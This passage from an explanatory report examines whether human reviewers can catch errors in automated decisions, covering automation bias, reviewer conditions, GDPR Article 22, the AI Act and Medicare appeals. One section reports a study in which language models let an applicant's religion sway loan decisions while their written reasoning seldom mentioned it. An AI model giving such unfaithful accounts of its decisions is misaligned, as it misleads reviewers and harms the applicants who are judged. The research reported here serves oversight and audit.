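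The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as detecting a fault in a cockpit, where a person could check the answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of behaviour, such as students' future grades, where mistakes are inevitable. The hotline score was a forecast, but finding the fault in it was a diagnostic task, because a worker could check whether the family had earlier referrals.

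The third reason is how good the reviewer is compared with the system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI systems did alone and together. It expressed the differences as *Hedges' g*, which is roughly in units of standard deviations, to compare experiments with different scoring systems.

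On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The average hides a sharp divide. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and others, which used the same set-up for different tasks:

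| Share of answers that were right | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. People who could barely spot a fake review had no good way of knowing which of the AI's answers to reject, which fits the break-even rule.

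The 106 experiments varied widely, and many used crowdworkers or students on tasks chosen for convenience, so the averages don't predict what will happen in a particular benefits office. AI systems have also improved a great deal since mid-2023. When a person and an AI work from the same information, the AI is now more likely to be the better of the two, and it was in such cases that people made the results worse.

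Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. Combinations of people and AI did an estimated 0.34 standard deviations better in the conditions with feedback, but the evidence is tentative and no experiment had deliberately varied feedback.

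Even if feedback works, it may be hard to provide outside the laboratory. A loan officer who wrongly approves an applicant will eventually hear about the default, but one who wrongly confirms a refusal will never find out that the applicant would have repaid. Missing outcomes of this kind made the bail study difficult, and they also keep reviewers from getting the feedback they would need to improve.

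### Whether reviewers overturn outputs evenly

Reviewers can also correct errors for some groups more readily than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign of this at the Allegheny hotline. After the tool arrived, the share of calls that workers investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls that should have had the "mandatory" label, that share rose for both groups and didn't depend on how poor the family's neighbourhood was.

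Lee and colleagues describe a later study of the same hotline, in which Hao-Fei Cheng and others (2022) compared the workers' decisions with what the algorithm would have done by itself. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% with the workers. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the decisions were more accurate, but it shows that workers' discretion can counteract a disparity in a score.

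Lee and colleagues also describe Alex Albright's study of a Kentucky reform that based recommended bail decisions on defendants' risk scores. Judges replaced the recommendation with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention.

In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges released the two groups at more similar rates than the algorithm would have. These judges also tended to predict misconduct well, so the city's judges didn't generally have to sacrifice accuracy to be fairer. For most judges, however, overturning the algorithm didn't reduce the racial gap.

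Some uneven overturning may be deliberate. Lee and colleagues, summarising work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, report that Virginia judges who saw risk scores at sentencing were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. The judges may have accepted that young people reoffend more often but still considered youth a reason for a shorter sentence. An auditor who only compared overturn rates by age would count this as bias, though many people would call it good judgement.

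## What a reviewer needs in order to overturn a decision

A reviewer needs the authority and capability to change a decision (premise 4). Organisations often assume that their reviewers have both. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists several such assumptions, including that reviewers know what to do, have working tools for overriding the system, and aren't swayed by its recommendations. It gives examples of systems for which these assumptions proved false.

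*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises Sterz and others' requirements for an effective reviewer, which the EDPS also uses. The reviewer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. In practice, an organisation can check whether its reviewers have authority, evidence, competence, time, freedom from penalties and independence.

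### Authority to change the result

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

An organisation can test whether reviewers have the authority to overturn decisions by taking a sample of the decisions they changed and checking whether each change took effect. For example, it can check whether the bank paid out the loan or the debt collector stopped calling. It should also ask reviewers which decisions they wanted to change but didn't, because overrides that were forbidden don't appear in the records.

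### Evidence beyond the output

The Swiss students who had only the same facts as the model could add nothing to its predictions, while the Allegheny hotline workers could open the family's file. But extra facts help only if the reviewer knows what they mean. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that when researchers added facts from the case reports to a model of the decisions of the bail judges discussed in the previous section, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions less accurately. Perhaps only the better judges used those facts consistently.

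A simple way to check whether reviewers are using new information is to have them write down the fact that changed their mind. Under the ICO's *Human review*, a guide to auditing AI systems, organisations are expected to log every override and the reasons for it. If the reasons never mention anything the system lacked, the reviewers are probably just second-guessing it using the same data.

### Competence in the subject and in the system's limits

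Expertise doesn't fully protect a reviewer from a bad recommendation. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong, and in which cases. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. An officer can be very good at police work without knowing that most of the alerts are false.

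The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, since research has found that seeing failures reduces automation bias. Green cites older studies in which training reduced the bias but never eliminated it. An organisation can check what its reviewers know by asking them how often the system errs in the cases they handle and comparing their answers with the measured rate. It can also give them old cases whose outcomes it knows.

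### Time

Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how a time limit affects errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but about 7% of the time the experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one.

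Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. The result is tentative because there were only 28 participants. It applies best to decisions about amounts, such as the size of a debt, because errors in approve-or-refuse decisions don't vary in degree.

A short delay can help if it comes at the right moment. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing people to wait 10 seconds before they answered reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. When their trust was low, delaying the recommendation with an "AI is thinking" message did not help.

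Organisations can record how long each review takes and compare it with how long an experienced colleague needs to read the same file. If the file takes ten minutes and the typical review lasts forty seconds, the reviewers aren't reading it.

### Freedom from penalties for disagreeing

A loan officer who approves someone against the system's advice will have to explain any default, but a wrongful refusal is rarely discovered. So even without a formal penalty for overriding the system, it is safer for the officer to follow its advice to refuse.

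*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates this pressure from the information that a recommendation carries. Judges in Kentucky could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants rated low or moderate. The ratings stayed the same, so a judge who already used them learned nothing new about the defendant. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

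Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants nevertheless rose by 50%. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which had been optional, and this may explain part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

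Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face if a released defendant committed a crime, because they could point out that the legislature had recommended release. The data fit this explanation but don't measure blame, and some judges may have deferred to the legislature's view of who should go free. In Kentucky the pressure helped defendants, but a recommendation to refuse a loan would push a reviewer towards refusal.

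McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show how much damage this could do. In their model, a recommendation acts as a default that is costly to depart from. Take the bank that treats an unpaid loan as nine times as bad as turning away a sound borrower, and so approves anyone whose risk is at most 10%. Suppose the system recommends refusal, and the reviewer expects trouble if they approve the loan and the borrower defaults. If this personal cost, Δ, is ten times the cost of a wrongful refusal, the reviewer's limit falls to

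1 ÷ (1 + 9 + Δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%.

An applicant then sends in an employment contract, which convinces the reviewer that her risk is 7%. By the bank's own standard, the reviewer should approve the loan, but the reviewer still refuses it.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the system should sometimes withhold its recommendation, especially when it is least certain, so the reviewer has nothing to defy. Their work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large Δ is in any real office.

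Rewards can also make people more willing to disagree with AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a new payment scheme significantly reduced over-reliance in an experiment with 180 people. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy made those with AI advice more accurate and more likely to override it. The advice also made people less willing to admit doubt, and a reviewer who doesn't admit doubt is unlikely to ask the applicant for another document. Without payment for accuracy, people declined to answer 35% of the time when they had no advice, but only 1% of the time when they had it. Payment raised the 1% to 7%.

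Targets can discourage reviewers from overturning decisions. The EDPS reports that many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review, partly because they had targets for the number of notices. To check for such pressure, an organisation can count the forms and approvals needed to confirm a decision and to overturn one. It can also check whether reviewers get into trouble for wrongly confirming a decision or for wrongly overturning one.

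### Independence

A reviewer who has nothing to fear from overturning a decision may still have a reason to agree with the system, for example because their own department bought it or because they made the original decision. Nobody threatened the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, but those interviewed said they would put their company first.

Most of the evidence on independence comes from individual cases. Before England's 2020 exam results, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the grading model. According to the EDPS, the regulator responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, and its own external advisory group had no power to change the model.

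The ICO wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines that reflect this. An organisation can test independence by sending a sample of reviewed cases to people outside the department without telling them the outcome of the first review. If the department confirmed 95% of the decisions and the outsiders only 80%, the organisation should find out why, because the gap alone doesn't show which group is right.

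### Whether explanations help people find errors

Recent experiments give little support for the idea, often hoped for by organisations, that reviewers will catch more errors if the system explains its output. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation, ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People who saw them followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

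Other experiments also suggest that explanations affect how willing people are to agree with an output more than how well they can tell whether it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who had seen a wrong prediction got 33.67% of the answers right both before and after reading the explanation.

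The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which people had first disagreed with a wrong suggestion. When shown a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with some experience.

Explanations can help when they tell people something they didn't know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examined two earlier studies. Explanations reliably improved people's ability to spot deceptive texts, but they added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained hardly anything readers couldn't see for themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five further studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the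 answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. An explanation such as "Refused because the file contains no proof of income" meets that condition, since a reviewer can check the file for a payslip, but a chart of forty weighted factors probably doesn't.

Evaluative AI sets out the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of defending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this approach on people identifying which legal provision some online content broke. The AI's errors reduced participants' accuracy less than with conventional explanations, but participants took longer to decide.

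### Judging the case before seeing the output

Another approach is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's. According to *AI Watchdog*, measures of this kind reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias. They worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

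Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a stricter version, in which the people deciding never see the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this with more than 41,000 earlier human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrests. The method beat the usual one of giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

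The method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate. People who had already reached their own answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. But people with their own answer were also reluctant to accept good advice, and took it only 34% of the time.

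This difference matters for review on request. The separate judgements gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong, so they stop being better once the AI is wrong in roughly 47% of cases. In the earlier benefits example, 51% of the flagged claims were honest. If the same figures applied there, an agency would do slightly better to have reviewers form a view from the claimant's documents before looking at the output.

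### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can read a loan application, decide on it and write a fluent explanation. A reviewer may easily take that explanation for a record of how the model reached its decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion, and counted how often the decision changed. They called a factor hidden if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions but the model's written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

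One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

A reviewer who reads only the refusal will find a sensible argument about debt. The reviewer won't learn much either by deleting the sentence about religion and running the application again, because an effect of 3.7 points changes few decisions and a model may give different answers to the same application. Arcuschin and colleagues needed up to 2,500 applications to detect such effects, so the organisation has to run these tests itself. The reviewer can still check whether the facts the model cites are true and justify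 a refusal under the lender's own policy.

### Power over one case and power over the rule

A reviewer could meet all six conditions and still have power over only one file, which leaves a fault like the badly drawn age band in place for everyone else. To remove the fault, the reviewer needs the power to question the rule, report the fault to someone who must respond, or suspend the system.

Individual reviewers may not notice such a fault. Suppose twelve reviewers each overturn two refusals a month because of the age band. Each would see only an occasional oddity, but a shared log with reasons would show 24 overturns a month for the same reason. The organisation could decide in advance that after, say, ten overturns for the same reason, a named manager must investigate and reply by a fixed date.

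The ICO suggests that organisations prepare a fallback in case reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the whole system. They can switch to partly or fully manual decisions while developers fix the fault, and agree how long this arrangement will last. Suspending the system may delay people's benefits, and one mistaken reviewer shouldn't be able to stop thousands of payments. It therefore makes sense to let every reviewer report a problem but only a few people suspend the system. A drill with a planted fault would show how long a report takes to reach the people who can suspend it.

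### Measuring whether review works

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener at once whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends doing the same for reviewers of automated decisions, partly because people stop paying attention when real errors are rare.

A lender could mix 50 invented applications, with outputs known to be wrong, into its reviewers' work. If the reviewers overturn 30, the estimated share of wrong outputs that they overturn, s, is 60%, though the true figure could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. The lender also needs invented cases in which the output is right, to estimate f, the share of right outputs that reviewers overturn. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overestimate s.

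An organisation can test consistency by having a second person repeat some reviews. The sample should include confirmed decisions as well as overturned ones, because the confirmed decisions include any errors the first reviewer missed. Two reviewers who agree may share the same mistake, so the organisation should compare their answers with later evidence where it can. Time per case is easier to measure but less informative. A forty-second review of a long file is a bad sign, but a reviewer can spend an hour on a file and still get it wrong.

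The overturn rate is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, then

overturn rate = es + (1 − e)f.

Very different combinations give the same rate, as these invented examples for 1,000 outputs show:

| | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Overturn rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, excellent reviewer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
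| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 10 | 40 | 5% | 230 |
| Poor system, skilled reviewer | 300 | 270 | 30 | 30% | 60 |
| Good system, overconfident reviewer | 50 | 25 | 275 | 30% | 300 |

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about how independent their judgement was. It does, but excellent reviewers of a good system could also overturn only 5% of its recommendations. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An organisation that responded with an overturn quota would push its reviewers to reject correct outputs.

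### Green's objection to human oversight

Green mainly argues that governments shouldn't rely on reviewers. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rarely cite evidence that this oversight works. He accepts that the Allegheny staff caught many errors, but says most research shows that people overrule algorithms badly. Even the policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight rely on measures such as explanations, which he thinks do little good.

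Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look safe and shifts blame from the people who chose them to the people who operate them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigation, though the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks better reviewers wouldn't solve this problem, because if a system violates people's rights even when it is accurate, good reviewers only make it harder to oppose.

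Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead, in two stages. An agency must first make a written case that an algorithm suits the decision and is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also provide experimental evidence that they can, first from tests with members of the public and then from tests with the staff who would do the work. The agency then publishes its case, and can't use the system until the public or an elected body approves it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

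This would have been a serious obstacle for Robodebt, because the department running it had never modelled how many debts income averaging would get wrong. It gives less protection to someone whose case doesn't fit an otherwise good system. An agency could pass both stages and still misjudge a claimant whose file has the wrong dates.

One reply to Green is that the failures he describes are design problems. Sterz and others set out what effective oversight requires, and the EDPS recommends ways to provide it, such as more time, better training and a second reviewer for critical decisions. But listing requirements doesn't show that meeting them works, and none of the experiments above tested all six conditions together. The EDPS also describes Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that reviewers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. Laux would rotate reviewers,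 have several people decide together, publish tests of their performance and let people challenge the results in court. His proposal is compatible with much of what Green wants, although it still relies on human reviewers.

Another reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who judge the same information as the algorithm, often quickly. He extends his conclusion to review on request, which he also rightly criticises for being slow and for leaving it to people to complain after the harm is done. But his evidence doesn't show that a reviewer will do badly when a claimant brings payslips that disprove the debt, because the reviewer then has information the algorithm never had.

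Green wants everyone to assume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise, though he doesn't want to abolish it. His demand is reasonable when an agency cites its reviewers as the reason a risky system is safe to use, but it would not justify refusing to look at the payslips.

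## Legal rights to human review and what appeals show

A lender in the EU that won't look at a refused applicant's payslips may be breaking the law, depending on how it made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

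An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

### Why a rubber stamp doesn't count

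The right to review applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. A lender could try to avoid it by paying someone to spend a few seconds clicking "confirm" on each refusal, then arguing that a person had made the decision. Regulators therefore count people as involved only if they really consider the case and can change the result.

This standard matters both when the lender makes the decision and when someone reviews it. If human involvement in the decision is a formality, the decision is still solely automated and the applicant keeps the right to a review. If the review is also a formality, the lender hasn't provided the review the applicant was entitled to. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO expects the reviewer to have access to all the data the system used and to consider any evidence the person sends in. The organisation should also record how the reviewer examined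 the case.

Article 22 no longer applies once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. If a loan officer does so in the original refusal, the applicant loses the right to have a second person review it. The test does not measure whether the officer's involvement improved the decision. The bail judges discussed earlier had full authority over each case, yet an estimated 90% of them chose worse than the algorithm.

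### Scores from another company

Often one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a low score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The agency told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

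In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled (in case C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with an insufficient score. The judges worried that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the credit agency would have no duty to explain the bank's decision.

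The Court set no percentage for when a bank draws "strongly" on a score. If the score nearly always determines the result, the applicant has the Article 22 rights, whether or not the bank has good reason to rely on it.

But a review at the agency may not get her the loan. SCHUFA's staff could remove a debt that belonged to someone else with the same name, but they couldn't do much with a new employment contract if the score doesn't consider employment. The bank could take the contract into account, but if its officer played a meaningful part in the refusal, she may have no right under Article 22 to make the bank reconsider.

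### What an explanation lets someone challenge

The Court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of the agency's automated assessment. Chambers, a legal publisher, summarises the ruling as giving people a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions. The agency has to explain which of the customer's data it used and how, in terms she can follow, so a complicated formula is not enough. If the agency claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

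The Court suggested that an agency could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This would help some of the people in this report's examples more than others:

- The 35-year-old in the age band of 20 to 39 might learn that the lender would have accepted her at 40. That would give her a good reason to ask how it had chosen its bands.
- The nurse who moved twelve times would learn, if the lender's limit were a 10% risk, that it would have accepted her with no more than one move. She still wouldn't know that the lender had no past borrowers who had moved more than four times.
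- The applicant who signed a permanent contract yesterday could see that the list of data used didn't include the contract, and send it in.

People with an unrecorded fact on their side probably gain the most, because they can supply it themselves.

### Whether Article 22 has changed

The EU's Article 22 still has its original wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital law. The new version would have listed the cases in which an organisation may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have agreed. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed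 the apparent removal of the new structure from the Council's text.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise text from May, restored the "right not to be subject to" such decisions. But its explanatory notes kept another of the Commission's ideas, that an organisation may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a person could have made it. This would spare a lender that automates its refusals to save money from having to explain why automation was *necessary*. Neither version rewrites the paragraph that contains the right to human intervention.

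EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Negotiations can start only once Parliament has adopted its position, White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

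### The UK's new rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use "special category" data, such as someone's health, ethnicity or religion. The law firm Slaughter and May contrasts these onerous rules with the more relaxed ones for other data. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful involvement.

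Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes the ICO's description of the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK lender that uses no special category data no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract. But Article 22C requires it to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, give them human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the result. The law now relies more on individuals noticing a bad decision and objecting to it.

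The ICO says in its draft that applicants need information about their own decision, because they can't work out what to challenge from a general privacy notice. For a loan, this might include the data used, the period it covered and the risk factors the system identified. The organisation must respond to a challenge within one month, but can take two more if the request is complex, and someone trying to buy a house may lose it in that time.

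The guidance is not yet final. The consultation was due to close on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The Information Commission, which has a new structure but the same powers, replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

### Why spot checks are not enough

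The draft also rejects spot checks as a substitute for human intervention. Suppose a lender checks a random 5% of its refusals. A wrongly refused applicant has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, and she can't improve her chances by objecting. Even if her case is selected, the checker reads only the file that led to the refusal and doesn't ask her for evidence missing from it, such as her employment contract.

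Reviews on request miss errors that nobody contests, but spot checks can find them, so an organisation has good reason to offer a right to review and also run spot checks.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those for scoring credit or sifting job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

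Neither article entitles a refused applicant to a review. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The applicant still has to rely on Article 22 or another law to require a person to review the case.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate. Two reviewers like those in the face-matching study, judging independently, would both confirm only 4% of the most difficult false matches, but also only 45% of the true ones. Missing that many true matches may be acceptable when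 a false one could lead to the wrong person's arrest.

Organisations may not have the information they need for the oversight Article 14 requires. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment tools built on another company's language model. The tool's developer may not get enough technical detail from that company to show that it complies with the Act, and the employer who buys the tool may then struggle to oversee it.

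These duties don't apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council approved amendments to the Act in June. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Four in five appeals succeed

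Organisations rarely publish what happens after people ask for a review, but US health insurance is an exception. People on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those aged 65 and over, can choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which is run by a private insurer. These insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, analyses insurers' reports to the government. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these refusals (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed (roughly 380,000).

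Many people may have waited for care that their insurer later agreed to pay for. But KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. If a doctor leaves out a scan and then sends it with the appeal, the insurer can be right both to refuse the request and to approve it later.

The figures also don't show which refusals involved an algorithm, because insurers report totals for each contract with the government without specifying the type of treatment or whether software assessed the request. People may have made some of these refusals without software, so the 80.7% overturn rate is not an error rate for AI.

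### The nH Predict lawsuit

In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, in a case about the exact role of an algorithm called nH Predict. The tool, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home.

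They allege the company used the tool to cut off care that the patients' doctors considered necessary, and disciplined employees who departed from the tool's estimates. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff plan care and that medical directors decide on coverage under Medicare's rules.

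In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the case depends partly on whether they did. The ruling didn't settle whether the allegations were true.

If the families are right about the discipline, a doctor's signature on each refusal wouldn't prove much. A European court might ask whether the medical directors drew strongly on the estimate. US law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but Medicare requires a doctor or another suitable professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they could use algorithms to help with decisions only if each decision rested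 on the individual patient's circumstances. An algorithm that relied on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history and doctor's notes would break the rules.

### Medicare's AI pilot

On 1 January 2026 CMS began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself. The pilot, called WISeR, covers a short list of treatments in six states. According to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026), it could affect about 6.4 million people.

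In each state, a private company uses AI to screen requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS says licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to reject a request. But the companies earn up to 20% of what Medicare saves on care it doesn't pay for. A clinician who works for one of them has the authority to approve a request, but may not have much independence from an employer that earns more when requests are rejected.

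Terzo reports that two of the companies rejected 5,944 requests in three months and left one request unanswered for 83 days. These figures became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records. A count of rejections can't show how many were wrong or how often the clinicians disagreed with the software. A doctor can also resubmit a rejected request with more documents, and an approval then corrects the result without an appeal.

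### What an overturn rate can prove

Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests, ten patients appeal, and reviewers reverse eight of the refusals. Assume that the reviewers were right in all ten cases. Nobody has reviewed the other 90 refusals, so the total number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from eight, if those 90 were all right, to 98, if they were all wrong.

Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. The share of refusals that were wrong is then

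at least ar, and at most 1 − a(1 − r).

The gap between the two is always 1 − a, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate moves both limits up but doesn't bring them any closer together. Applied to the US figures, the formula gives very wide ranges:

| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Wrong refusals, at least | Wrong refusals, at most |
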